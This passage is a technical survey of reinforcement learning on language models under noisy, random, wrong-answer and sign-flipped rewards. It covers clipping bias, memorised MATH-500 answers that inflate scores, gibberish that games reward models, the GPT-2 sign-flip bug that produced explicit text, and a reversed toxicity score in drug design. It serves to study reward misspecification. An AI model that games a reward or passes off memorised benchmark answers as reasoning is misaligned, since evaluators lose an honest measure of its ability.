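Other rewards with a negative J have done much less harm. Wu and colleagues also trained models on deliberately wrong labels. The reward was 1 for matching the model's own most common wrong answer and 0 for anything else, including the right answer, so J was negative, as it is with any wrong answer key. Qwen2.5-Math-7B still improved noticeably on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 competition problems, but the same reward had little effect on Llama3.1-8B-Instruct or harmed it. Wu and colleagues attribute the Qwen result to memorised benchmark answers.

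Gupta and Joshi describe a similar test by Zhu and Kang (2026), who replaced correct labels with wrong answers from the model itself. Average accuracy over five maths benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when they replaced 10% of the labels and by 9.8 points when they replaced all of them, which still left it well above zero.

An inverted reward treats all wrong answers alike, so nonsense scores as high as a careful solution with a slip at the end. A wrong answer key rewards only one particular wrong answer, usually a tempting one. To produce that answer, a model still has to read the problem, work through it and present a result in the expected format, and these habits also help with problems whose labels the model never sees. J is negative in both cases and doesn't capture this difference, because the errors of a wrong answer key depend on more than whether a response is correct.

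### Flipping whole questions

Most experiments with flipped rewards stay above J = 0. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 maths problems and reversed all the rewards for a randomly chosen fraction f of the questions, so J averages 1 − 2f over the questions. They used PPO, the algorithm from which GRPO descends. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward and uses this prediction as the baseline, instead of comparing responses within a group. They sampled four responses per question and used no KL penalty.

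With clean rewards, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from about 5% to a peak of 75.85%. With rewards flipped on 40% of questions (J = 0.2), it still reached 72.02%. Lv and colleagues write that training collapses at 50%. Gupta and Joshi interpret the same result as a failure to learn, which the equation predicts for J = 0. It is hard to distinguish collapse from a failure to learn when the model starts at 5% accuracy.

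Most of the climb from 5% to 72% probably came from learning to present answers in a way the checker could read. In tests by Wu and colleagues, the same Qwen2.5-7B solved 67.6% of MATH-500 without further training when it received the bare question, and 40.0% when the question came in the model's official chat format. Compared with the 67.6% score, training with clean rewards added about 8 points, and training with 40% of the rewards flipped added about 4.

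Another experiment by Lv and colleagues supports this reading. They ignored the answers and rewarded the model for using any of 40 phrases typical of careful reasoning, such as "First I need to". Accuracy peaked at 70.21%, then declined as the model kept revisiting its own reasoning until it ran out of space. Lv and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to reason before this training, and that wrongly rewarded solutions still contain useful reasoning. The second idea isn't needed to explain why accuracy rose in the flipped-reward run, since with J = 0.2 right answers still earn more reward on average than wrong ones. But it may help explain how fast accuracy rose, because flipping the rewards on 40% of questions cuts the average push toward right answers to a fifth of its full strength, and the run slowed much less than that would suggest.

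Lv and colleagues flipped whole questions because they expected flips of single responses to do little more than slow training. But in *An Imperfect Verifier Is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) found that flipping single responses did more harm than flipping whole groups on programming problems. According to Gupta and Joshi, flipping up to 15% of whole groups kept the best validation reward within 2 points of the clean run, while flipping 10% of individual responses lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

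There is good reason to expect this with GRPO. Suppose a model always solves a problem. If the verifier flips the rewards for the whole group, all eight responses get the same wrong reward, so their advantages are zero and the model does not change. If the verifier instead flips each response's reward with a probability of 10%, about 57% of groups contain both right and wrong rewards, and the updates from those groups are pure noise. PPO lacks this protection because its critic cannot predict which questions have flipped rewards. When a model fails all four attempts at a flipped question, all four earn a higher reward than the critic predicted, and PPO reinforces them.

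Lv and colleagues also trained on open-ended requests, scoring responses with reward models of varying accuracy, which are networks that learn from human ratings to predict how helpful a response is. In head-to-head comparisons, the policy trained with an 85% accurate reward model had a net advantage of only 4% over the policy trained with a 75% accurate one. The policy trained with a 65% accurate reward model was much worse. If that accuracy applies to equal numbers of good and bad responses, it corresponds to J = 0.3, which is higher than the 0.2 at which the maths run did well. A learned reward model's mistakes follow patterns, which probably makes them more harmful than random flips at the same J.

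### When noise lowers the end point

According to "rate, not fate", a positive J should cost only time. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, prove that this stops being true once training includes a KL penalty. In their model of GRPO, each round of training fully maximises the penalised objective, and the process comes to rest where

odds of a correct answer = (the reference model's odds) · exp(J / (βσ)).

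Here β is the weight of the penalty, as before, and σ is taken at the resting point. As long as J is positive, the policy ends up better than the reference model. But random errors make J/σ smaller, so the policy ends up worse than it would have with clean rewards, however long training lasts.

How much the noise lowers final accuracy depends heavily on β. If the reference model is right half the time and the verifier flips a quarter of its verdicts (J = 0.5), accuracy stops at about 74% at β = 1, while with clean rewards it approaches 100%. At β = 0.04, the value used in *DeepSeekMath*, accuracy reaches practically 100% even with the noisy verifier. At that setting, noise lowers final accuracy noticeably only when J is small. With J = 0.1 and a reference model that is right 5% of the time, for example, accuracy stops at about 89%.

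The proof assumes a positive J, but the formula also works for a negative one. For the error rates in the collapsed run by Rad and colleagues, with a reference accuracy of 12.8% and β = 0.04, it gives a resting accuracy of about 0.09%, so a KL penalty of ordinary strength would not have prevented the collapse in the long run.

El Mansouri and colleagues flipped the verdict on each response independently, on maths and programming tasks. Gupta and Joshi report that the resulting losses ranged from 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending strongly on the model. Unless β was large or J was close to zero, the lower resting point explains little of the bigger losses. The length of training and the details of the algorithm are more likely causes. Each run made a fixed number of passes through the data, without clipping the updates. In a short additional test, restoring clipping raised the accuracy of the noisy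 run by about 6 points.

### Why the model matters

The clearest disagreement with the sign rule above J = 0 comes from Llama-3.1-8B. Gupta and Joshi report that its training collapsed when Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards on 30% of questions, although J was still 0.4. Qwen2.5-7B coped with 40%, and Lv and colleagues report that the smaller Qwen2.5-3B also coped well with noise. They attribute the difference to Llama's weaker reasoning, which also held it back with clean rewards.

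Low accuracy at the start can't be the full explanation, because Qwen2.5-7B also began at about 5%. But Qwen could solve most of the problems and mainly had to change how it presented its answers. Once it had, many of its responses were right, and the verdicts could separate good responses from bad ones. Llama-3.1-8B seems to have lacked that ability, since Wu and colleagues measured 1.6% on MATH-500 with the bare question. A model that fails 98% of the time gets all four attempts at a question wrong about 92% of the time. With PPO and flips of whole questions, nearly every update then reflects which questions happened to be flipped. The average update still favours right answers because J is positive, but the noise may wreck the model before that average has any effect.

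It is hard to say how common such failures are, because 44 of the 46 policy-training studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey use a Qwen model.

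## Why an uninformative reward may still change a policy

In theory, a random reward doesn't change a policy on average, and the J = 0 run on programming problems closely matched this prediction. But in *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025), training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards.

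The theory assumes that the optimiser adds no bias, but GRPO's clipping may add some. The gain could also come from the model or the benchmark.

### Five rewards, one model

Shao and colleagues kept the training problems and settings the same and changed only the rule for giving a response a reward of 1. Accuracy started at 49.4%.

| Reward | A response earns 1 if | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
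| Correct answer | it matches the true answer | 29.1 points |
| Majority vote | it matches the untrained model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 points |
| Wrong answer | it matches a most common answer that is wrong | 24.1 points |
| Random | a coin lands heads | 21.4 points |
| Format | it puts any answer in a box | 13.8 points |

Accuracy also rose by 15 to 20 points when the chance of a random reward was 70%, 30% or 0.1% instead of 50%, though at different speeds. At 0.1%, about 98% of groups of 16 responses contain no reward and so produce no update. GRPO partly makes up for this by dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which gives a rare reward a larger advantage. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (Wang, Basu and colleagues, 2026) calculates that a lone rewarded response in a group of 16 has an advantage of 3.87, compared with 1 for a rewarded response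 in an evenly split group.

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so it penalises the responses that a random reward misses. If the model is mostly right, most of the responses in both the rewarded and penalised groups are right. Shao and colleagues therefore reject the explanation that a random reward changes the policy by mostly rewarding right answers.

Other models gained much less. Accuracy for the Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed flat or fell with random, wrong-answer and format rewards, and the two OLMo models improved substantially only with correct labels. Size also mattered, since Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B needed more than 100 steps to benefit from random rewards, while the 7B model improved within 50.

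### One wrong answer or any wrong answer

The 24.1-point gain from rewarding wrong answers is another case where J is negative but the policy doesn't collapse. Comparing the advantages shows precisely how this differs from full inversion. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 10% of the time, gives one common wrong answer 40% of the time, and produces scattered mistakes and nonsense the other 50%.

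| Response | Advantage if only the favourite wrong answer earns 1 | Advantage if every wrong answer earns 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | −0.82 | −3.00 |
| Favourite wrong answer | +1.22 | +0.33 |
| Other mistakes and nonsense | −0.82 | +0.33 |

J is negative in both cases (−0.44 and −1), but only full inversion encourages nonsense.

The choice of training questions also limited how much the reward could harm the model. Shao and colleagues kept only questions on which the model's most common answer was wrong, so it had relatively few correct answers to lose. They suggest that many of the wrong answers were close to the right ones, so rewarding them would reinforce mostly sound reasoning. They also suggest that the model learned from the reward to present its answer in a form the checker could read. That probably isn't the full explanation, since the format reward trained this directly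 and added only 13.8 points.

### How clipping favours likely tokens

A random reward has no favourite answer, so its effect needs another explanation. Shao and colleagues point to clipping.

GRPO software often samples a batch of responses and then updates the policy several times on the same batch. For each token (a word or part of a word), let ρ be its current probability divided by its probability when the batch was sampled. With a clip range of 0.2, the algorithm maximises

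min(ρ · A, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) · A),

where A is the response's advantage and the clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. A positive advantage therefore stops acting above 1.2, and a negative one below 0.8.

Random advantages average to zero, so their upward and downward pushes on a token's probability cancel out on average while it stays between 0.8 and 1.2 times its old value. Above that range, clipping removes the effect of positive advantages, and the remaining negative ones push the probability back down. The reverse happens below the range, so clipping tends to keep each token's probability near its old value.

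Wu and colleagues illustrate the resulting bias with a token whose old probability is 0.85. Its ceiling is 1.2 × 0.85 = 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping never limits its increases. If its probability falls below the floor of 0.68, clipping leaves only the upward pushes. The token therefore gains probability on average. A token at 0.5 has a floor of 0.4 and a ceiling of 0.6, and their effects cancel.

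We can extend the comparison by measuring the distance to each limit in log-odds, the quantity that the updates moved in the two-answer model.

| Old probability | Floor | Ceiling | Distance to floor | Distance to ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.008 | 0.012 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 0.85 | 0.68 | 1.02 | 0.98 | Out of reach |

In log-odds, the clipping ceiling and floor are equally far from a token's current probability only when that probability is exactly 0.5. Above 0.5 the ceiling is further away, and below it the floor is. If random updates are equally likely to move a token's log-odds up or down, clipping therefore makes likely tokens more likely and unlikely ones less likely. Each new batch resets the limits around the new probabilities, so small shifts can add up. The bias may still be weak, because a token at 0.85 has to move a long way before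 it reaches its floor.

Shao and colleagues tested this by removing clipping. They switched it off in one run and changed the batch sizes in two others so that each batch produced only one update, which keeps ρ at 1. Random rewards with clipping added about 21 points, while the runs without it showed no robust improvement. But repeating the unclipped runs with other random seeds gave very unstable results, and some runs reached high accuracy by chance.

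### What the bias could amplify

Making likely tokens more likely helps only if the model's likely behaviour is also its better behaviour. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's habit of writing Python code fits this condition. Before training, the model wrote code in 65% of its MATH-500 solutions, although it couldn't run the code and had to make up the output. Solutions with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28% for those without it. During training with random rewards, the share of solutions containing code gradually rose to as much as 95.6%.

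If accuracy within each group had stayed the same, this shift would have raised overall accuracy from 49.4% to about 59.5%, accounting for roughly half of the observed gain. A prompting experiment supports a causal link. When Shao and colleagues made the model begin every solution with a sentence saying it would use Python, accuracy rose by 15 points without any training. The same sentence lowered the accuracy of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6 points.

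Some models do worse when they write code. OLMo2-7B-SFT wrote code in 98% of its solutions and was right 21% of the time with code and 40% without. It got worse when trained with rewards for formatting or for wrong answers. When Shao and colleagues also withheld the reward from any response containing "python", it gained 8.9 points with the format reward and 5.5 with the wrong-answer reward.

Habits other than code can also be useful. The same ban removed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's gain from format rewards but left its MATH-500 gain from wrong-answer rewards intact. Shao and colleagues suggest that less repetitive writing may also have helped.

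### Had the model already seen the test?

Training might also bring out memorised answers. Wu and colleagues gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems word for word, and its continuations contained the correct answer for 53.6%. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. Neither model reproduced any of the problems in a version of LiveMathBench from May 2025. This is strong evidence that Qwen's training data included much of MATH-500.

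Results from two years of AIME, an American maths competition, also support this conclusion. In the same test, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 20% of the 2024 problems and none of the 2025 ones. Shao and colleagues found that random rewards raised accuracy by 10.2 points on the 2024 problems. On the 2025 problems, which postdate all their models' training data, the rewards other than correct labels changed accuracy by −0.4 to +4.5 points. These figures are rough because each year has only 30 problems.

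Wu and colleagues found that random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable improvement on newly generated arithmetic problems. Small gains on five-step problems faded on ten-step ones. They connect this result to clipping. On the ten-step problems, they measured typical token probabilities of around 0.5, where clipping doesn't systematically push probabilities up or down. Correct answers to the memorised MATH-500 problems tended to have high probabilities.

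The arithmetic test does not isolate memorisation, because its long calculations differ from MATH-500 in much more than novelty. A habit such as setting out a geometry problem in code might help on unseen competition problems but be useless for these calculations. Shao and colleagues also report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stays accurate when the numbers in familiar problems change, which simple recall of answers can't explain. But the model stops writing code when the scenario in a problem changes, so the habit may depend on familiar wording.

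The model also starts with a low score in the official chat format, and Wu and colleagues attribute much of the apparent gain to the model getting used to that format. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post by Shao's team, shows how sensitive the model is to its prompt. One irrelevant prompt raised its MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over the default prompt, and 300 steps of training on random rewards raised it by only two points more. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that before anyone claims training has improved reasoning, it should at least beat methods that need no training, such as showing the model a few worked examples.

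### The case against clipping

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, repeated the random-reward training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B several times and got nearly the opposite result. Accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. Clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens. They conclude that clipping does not provide a meaningful learning signal.

Even a small correction from clipping could change the policy over many responses. The argument against this is a calculation in which, at the settings used, the unclipped part of the training objective is at least 17 times as large as the correction. But with random rewards, the unclipped part averages to zero, so its sum over n responses grows only in proportion to √n. A correction that always pointed the same way would grow in proportion to n and, if the ratio were 17, catch up after about 17², or 289,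 responses. Clipping could also matter even if it is rare. If it affects one token in a thousand, a 1,000-token response contains one affected token on average, and a single token can decide whether the model writes code.

The repeated runs are better evidence that clipping is not the main cause, because accuracy often rose without it. Shao and colleagues also saw some unclipped runs improve, so the disagreement is about how often this happens and whether clipped runs improve reliably. Differences in prompts and software may explain some of the disagreement. Chen and colleagues also cite Oertell and others, who found no consistent benefit from random rewards and attributed the reported gains to details of the algorithm and the evaluation.

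Luck alone could hardly explain the gains in the two-answer model. Suppose all problems share one adjustable number and each step uses 16 responses to each of 128 problems. A typical random step is then 1/√2048 as large as a perfect-verifier step, and 300 random steps add up to only about 0.4 perfect-verifier steps. Real runs vary far more than that. One likely reason is that a response contains hundreds of tokens, and the random push on each token changes weights that affect all the others.

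### Entropy and model strength

Chen and colleagues instead link clipping to entropy, a measure of how widely a policy spreads its probability over different responses. In their random-reward runs, entropy fell with clipping and rose without it. Accuracy improved in some runs with clipping and some without, so lower entropy cannot explain all the gains.

Their analysis also shows that a random reward can change a policy even without clipping. For a policy with two options, the expected entropy falls if the more likely option has a probability below about 0.82 and rises if the probability is higher. This effect is proportional to the square of the step size, so the frozen regime, which describes only the average first-order update, does not rule it out.

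Concentrating the policy helps if most of its probability is already on correct responses. Chen and colleagues therefore expect strong models to benefit from random rewards on easy data, and weak models to stall or get worse on hard data. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on past AIME problems instead of the easier set, its accuracy fluctuated over 20 passes through the data with little improvement. Two stronger models, QwQ-32B and R1-Distill-Llama-8B, improved steadily at first on the same problems.

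Chen and colleagues explain why a model's strength matters by counting misplaced rewards. If c of the G responses in a group are correct, replacing a perfect verifier with a fair coin lowers the total reward of the correct responses, measured relative to the group mean, by c(G − c)/G on average. With G = 16, the average loss is 4 if half the responses are correct and 1.75 if 14 are. The variance of the loss is a quarter of its average, so a strong model, which gets most responses right, should have a smoother training curve, as they observed.

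But the formula gives the same 1.75 for a weak model with only 2 correct responses out of 16. It also does not predict that any model will improve, because the average loss exactly equals the advantage a perfect verifier would have given the correct responses, which leaves them with an average of zero. A model's strength may well matter, but this count explains the size of the swings better than their direction.

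Chen and colleagues also argue that contamination can't explain the gains, because R1-Distill-Llama-8B improved as well. Without clipping, its MATH-500 accuracy rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, then dropped sharply at around step 150, when the updates became too large. It also improved with clipping. However, they note that both the Llama model it was built from and the model it was distilled from show contamination on MATH-500. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B is better evidence, because it is potentially contaminated too but gained less. This suggests that contamination is not sufficient for a gain, though it may still be necessary.

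### Which explanations can be true together

Wu and colleagues combine clipping and contamination. Clipping would explain why training favours what the model already tends to do, and contamination would explain why that so often gives the right answer on MATH-500. Code and memorised answers can both contribute, although Wu and colleagues attribute most of the effect to memorisation. Contamination is also compatible with the role of model strength, since a model that has memorised a test will look strong on it.

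Researchers disagree about whether clipping explains the gains. Shao and colleagues left the exact mechanism open in June 2025, but presented clipping bias as the explanation in the abstract of their February 2026 revision. Chen and colleagues deny that clipping bias causes the gains. Settling this would take many paired runs that use the same prompt, software and random seeds and differ only in clipping.

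In the revised abstract, the team is also more cautious about the gains, saying they need not reflect any real improvement in capability. The team recommends *Spurious Rewards*-style training as a control for new methods in its summary for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. If random rewards do almost as well as a proposed reward, the proposed reward probably contributes little to the gain.

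*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks inside the model for signs of memorisation. It holds particular layers responsible for a switch from reasoning to recalling memorised answers during training. However, it counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. This would include a question that the model newly solved by writing better code, so the method cannot measure how much of the gain came from memory.

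### What a frozen policy would require

For a random reward to leave a policy unchanged, the reward must be independent of the response. If the software gives zero to every response that hits the length limit and a coin toss decides the rest, the reward still favours short responses. Each batch should produce only one update, so that clipping never takes effect. The steps also need to be small and the batches large, to limit drift and second-order changes in entropy.

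The choice of model matters because random updates change weights that many behaviors share. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is a poor choice for testing random rewards, since an irrelevant prompt can raise its score by 19 points and small changes to its weights might do the same. A better model would score about equally well with any sensible prompt and have no unused habit that could suddenly make it more accurate.

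The test should consist of new problems that resemble the training problems in style and difficulty, and the starting score should be the model's score before training with the best available prompt. Several runs are necessary, because a single run's score can rise by chance. None of the experiments described here meets all these conditions. Wu and colleagues used new problems but kept clipping in the objective, while the unclipped runs by Shao and by Chen measured accuracy on MATH-500.

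## What a policy turns into when it follows a reversed reward

An inverted verifier rewards broken code as highly as a tidy program with one bug, and almost any text is incorrect and so earns the reward. A high score is harder to get when a reward for cheerful writing is reversed, because the model has to write recognisably gloomy or offensive prose.

KL divergence can measure how specific a target is. Suppose a share c of a reference model's responses have some property, and a policy gives only those responses, in the same relative proportions. Its KL divergence from the reference model is then ln(1/c) nats. If the reference model answers correctly 13% of the time, a policy that is always right has a divergence of 2.04 nats, while one that is always wrong has a divergence of only 0.14 nats. The policy can therefore satisfy the inverted verifier almost without changing, and the reward does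 little to determine which wrong answers it gives. Reversing a score that ranks all texts from gloomy to cheerful leaves the target just as specific, because a policy that gives only the lowest 0.1% of responses has the same divergence, 6.9 nats, as one that gives only the highest 0.1%.

### Where coherence comes from

A specific target doesn't guarantee readable text, even if the reward has the correct sign. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released that year, to continue passages from books in a positive tone. In one experiment, the reward was the log-odds that a text was positive, according to a classifier of Amazon reviews. Without a KL penalty, the model continued quite different passages with the same words: "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The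 average score was about 8.0, which corresponds to a 99.97% probability of being positive. A bonus for varied output only produced different gibberish.

EleutherAI's *TRLX exploratory analysis* also notes that models trained without the KL penalty often produce gibberish that satisfies the reward model. Nonsense is therefore not a reliable sign of a reversed reward. The penalty keeps text coherent because, as RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* explains, it discourages responses that the reference model would not give.

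### The GPT-2 sign flip

In their main experiments, Ziegler and colleagues replaced the classifier with a reward model that learned from human choices. Raters saw four continuations of a passage and picked the most positive and happy one. Their instructions told them to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive text as strongly negative, even if it expressed a positive attitude. PPO then maximised the average of

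R = r − β · log(π / π₀),

where r is the reward model's score and π₀ is the original model. The log ratio averages to D(π ‖ π₀), so the average of R is the usual penalised objective.

While Ziegler and colleagues were training GPT-2, a reorganisation of their code introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. They were asleep during the run and noticed the problem only after it had finished. The model had quickly learned to write text that was not gibberish but was always sexually explicit, however innocent the opening passage. They call this "maximally bad output", but it was the worst only by the raters' instructions, a much narrower standard than the worst outcome a powerful system could cause.

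"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" explains that a reversed reward normally leads to incoherent text, but that this bug also reversed the KL penalty. We can check this explanation by working out what the algorithm would maximise under each combination of signs.

| Sign of r | Sign of the KL penalty | Objective | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | V(π, r) − β · D | Fluent text with a high score |
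| Reversed | Correct | −V(π, r) − β · D | Fluent text with a low score |
| Correct | Reversed | V(π, r) + β · D | Text that the original model almost never writes, with some preference for high scores |
| Reversed | Reversed | −V(π, r) + β · D | Text that the original model almost never writes, with some preference for low scores |

The last two rows reward divergence from the original model. Because D is convex, the best policy in these rows gives a single response to each prompt. A policy that always writes y has a divergence of log(1/π₀(y | x)), so the bonus is largest for the least likely text. GPT-2's continuations were 24 tokens long, with 50,257 possible tokens at each position, so always writing the least likely continuation gives a divergence of at least 24 · log 50,257, or about 260 nats. At β = 0.1, which Ziegler and colleagues used for one summarisation task, the bonus would be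 at least 26, while the reward model's scores for the original model's text have a standard deviation of only 1.

In practice, training doesn't necessarily find the least likely text. At the start, the policy equals the original model, and the bonus doesn't push it in any particular direction. Any text that then becomes more likely by chance earns a bonus for the increase, which pushes the policy further the same way.

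In some runs, the software could also make this worse. A controller adjusted β to hold the divergence near a target, raising β when the divergence was too high. If the penalty has the wrong sign, a higher β rewards divergence more strongly, so the controller increases the divergence it is meant to reduce. Each update changes β by at most 2%, which is enough to double it in 35 updates.

### Two flips or three?

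The explanation literally describes the last row of the table, where both signs are wrong. That combination would have destroyed the fluency that the bug supposedly preserved. The second row fits the result, but in that row only r is flipped, which should not usually produce incoherent text.

The account makes sense if "the reward" means the combined quantity R. Flipping R alone reverses both parts and leads to nonsense. If the penalty inside R already has the wrong sign, however, flipping R restores it:

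−(r + β · log(π / π₀)) = −r − β · log(π / π₀).

The penalty has then changed sign twice and r once, which gives the second row. In *The true story of how GPT-2 became maximally lewd*, a script for an educational video, Writer suggests that a single deleted minus sign could have caused this if both calculations used the same code. Writer presents this as a plausible guess, because OpenAI never revealed the exact details. OpenAI's announcement, *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019), gives the explanation in nearly the same words and doesn't settle the question.

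The effect of a sign error therefore depends on where the software applies the KL penalty. Developers can subtract it from the reward or add it to the training loss as a separate term. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (2025) proves that one common version of each has the same gradient, so the choice makes no difference while every sign is correct. If someone reverses the total reward, a penalty inside the reward is reversed too, and the policy could produce gibberish. A penalty in a separate loss term stays intact, and the policy could produce fluent abuse.

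Other details of the accident are also unclear. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that letting any rater stop the training could have prevented it, which implies that raters were seeing the model's output during the run. Writer describes a feedback loop in which raters' low ratings taught the reward model more about what they disliked, and so gave the reversed policy a better target. Comparisons between four explicit continuations could not have produced this loop, because picking the best of them doesn't show whether raters dislike explicit text in general. But when OpenAI collected labels during training, it also showed raters sets with two continuations from the original model and two from the current policy, and it could add these choices to the reward model's data. Raters would have rejected the explicit text in almost every one of these mixed sets.

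The released code contains another rule that a flip might have reversed. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) explains that the code replaces the score with −1 if a continuation has no full stop in the required range. If the flip came after this step, a continuation without that full stop would have earned +1. Explicit text with a score of −3 would still have earned more, at +3. The code also multiplies the reward model's scores by a ratio of two standard deviations, but this cannot have caused the flip because the ratio is always positive.

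Ziegler and colleagues did not publish samples or scores from the faulty run. A rerun could still test the four combinations, because Hugging Face closely matched the learning curves of OpenAI's original code on the same kind of task.

### The best policy under a reversed reward

The second row of the table has an exact solution. For a reversed reward and an intact penalty, the objective can be rewritten as

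−V(π, r) − β · D(π ‖ π₀) = β · log Z − β · D(π ‖ π*),

where

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(−r(x, y) / β) / Z

and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The term β · log Z does not depend on π, and D(π ‖ π*) is zero only when π equals π*. So π* is the only best policy. Ziegler and colleagues give the same formula for the correct reward, with +r in place of −r.

Take a reference model that answers 13% of questions correctly, rewards of 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect answers, and β = 0.5. Reversing the reward multiplies the weight of correct answers by exp(−2), or 0.135, and leaves the weight of incorrect ones unchanged. Accuracy becomes

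(0.13 × 0.135) / (0.13 × 0.135 + 0.87) ≈ 0.02.

The best policy under the reversed reward is therefore still right about 2% of the time. With the correct reward and the same β, the best policy would be right 52% of the time.

The formula also determines the mix of wrong answers. They all have the same reward, so their probabilities keep the same ratios as in the reference model. If the reference model gives 13% correct answers, 77% plausible mistakes and 10% nonsense, the reversed reward changes these shares to 2%, 87% and 11%. The policy makes the reference model's usual mistakes more often but doesn't learn new ones.

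A graded score changes the mixture much more. With the review classifier, r is the log-odds that a text is positive, so the factor exp(−r/β) that multiplies the text's weight is the odds that it is negative, raised to the power 1/β. At β = 0.5, this factor is 81 for a text that the classifier scores as 90% likely to be negative and 1/81 for one it scores as 90% likely to be positive. The policy shifts toward text that is both negative and natural.

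The penalty can allow a drastic change of subject while keeping the language natural. For the positive-tone task, Ziegler and colleagues aimed for a divergence of 10 nats. That is enough for a policy to write only a kind of text that the original model produces once in 22,000 attempts, because log 22,000 is about 10. *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* suggests, from intuition, that the penalty mostly works at the level of sentences and barely constrains a model's longer-term plans. The calculation supports this in one respect, because writing only a kind of text that the original model produces with probability c adds log(1/c) to the divergence once, whatever the text's length, provided the policy otherwise writes as the original model would.

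### Why an anchor cannot restore the direction

The formula for π* describes where training should end. Rad and colleagues also add a KL penalty to their bad-mass equation, to describe how a policy gets there:

dp/dt = −η · (J / σ(p)) · [p(1 − p)]² · C − β · p(1 − p) · [L(p) − L(p₀)].

Here L(p) = log[p / (1 − p)], p₀ is the reference model's bad mass and C is the earlier factor Σg² + Σb². The new term pulls p back toward p₀ from either side. The two terms cancel at an interior equilibrium p*, where

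β · [L(p*) − L(p₀)] = −η · (J / σ(p*)) · p*(1 − p*) · C.

If J is negative, the right-hand side is positive, so p* is above p₀ and the policy ends up worse than the reference model. If J is zero, p* equals p₀, and if J is positive, p* is below p₀. A larger β moves p* closer to p₀ but never past it. Rad and colleagues conclude that an anchor can prevent an extreme collapse but cannot make a misleading verifier useful.

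Their equation probably overstates how protective the anchor is, because its reward term contains [p(1 − p)]² while its penalty term contains only p(1 − p). An ordinary policy gradient would give both terms the squared factor. The slope of D with respect to the log-odds z is p(1 − p) · [L(p) − L(p₀)], and converting a change in z into a change in p multiplies this by p(1 − p) again. Both terms then have the same factor, which cancels at the equilibrium and leaves the formula by El Mansouri and colleagues.

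For the verifier whose accuracy collapsed on programming problems (J = −0.1), with a reference accuracy of 12.8%, C = 2 and a penalty rate of 0.04η, the equation by Rad and colleagues gives a resting accuracy of about 7%, compared with the earlier 0.09% from the formula by El Mansouri and colleagues. A developer who relied on the 7% figure would expect a damaged but usable model.

GRPO weakens the anchor further. The 2% in the earlier example is for raw rewards, but GRPO divides rewards by the group's standard deviation, which shrinks as correct answers become rare. In the two-answer model with groups of eight, this eventually multiplies the push toward wrong answers by √7, or about 2.6. At β = 0.5, accuracy then settles near 0.08%.

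A stronger penalty would limit useful learning about as much as it would limit the damage. With raw rewards and β = 5, accuracy starts at 13% and falls only to 10.9% under the reversed reward, but it also rises only to 15.4% under the correct reward.

### A reversed toxicity score

In a 2022 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Urbina and co-authors described a deliberate reward reversal. Their company designs drugs with software that proposes new molecules and scores them with predictive models. Predicted toxicity normally lowers a molecule's score. For a conference on the misuse of science, the researchers rewarded it instead, and the software proposed many molecules with high predicted toxicity, including some already known to be dangerous. The researchers did not make any of the molecules.

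The work by Urbina and co-authors is weak evidence about reinforcement learning in particular. They describe the scoring in terms of rewards and penalties, but their short article does not set out a policy-gradient update. It is safer to call the method score-guided generation, a broader category that includes reinforcement learning. Reversing a score reverses the ranking of the candidates under any search method, so the basic identity still applies, but the bad-mass equation may not.

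The toxicity predictor was useful in both directions because it had to distinguish harmful molecules from harmless ones, and changing the sign does not remove what it learned about the harmful ones. A unit test only separates working programs from all others, so it contains much less information about failure.

The exercise also reversed only one part of the score, so the software still favoured molecules with the other properties its designers wanted. Reversing every part would have favoured molecules that were toxic but otherwise poor candidates. The GPT-2 bug likewise reversed the preference for positive text but left the preference for natural language in place. Both systems produced competent results because most of the original objective was unchanged.

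### When the opposite is coherent

A policy can learn a coherent opposite only if the reversed reward favors something specific. The inverted arithmetic reward did not, since an answer of 0 earned nearly full marks on almost every problem. The GPT-2 raters, however, were told to reject explicit text, which gave the reversed reward a specific target. This rule may have stood out because the rest of the task was so subjective. On ordinary sets of four continuations, two raters agreed on the most positive one only 38% of the time, compared with 25% for random choices. The rule probably gave the reward model a more consistent pattern to learn than differences in mood did.

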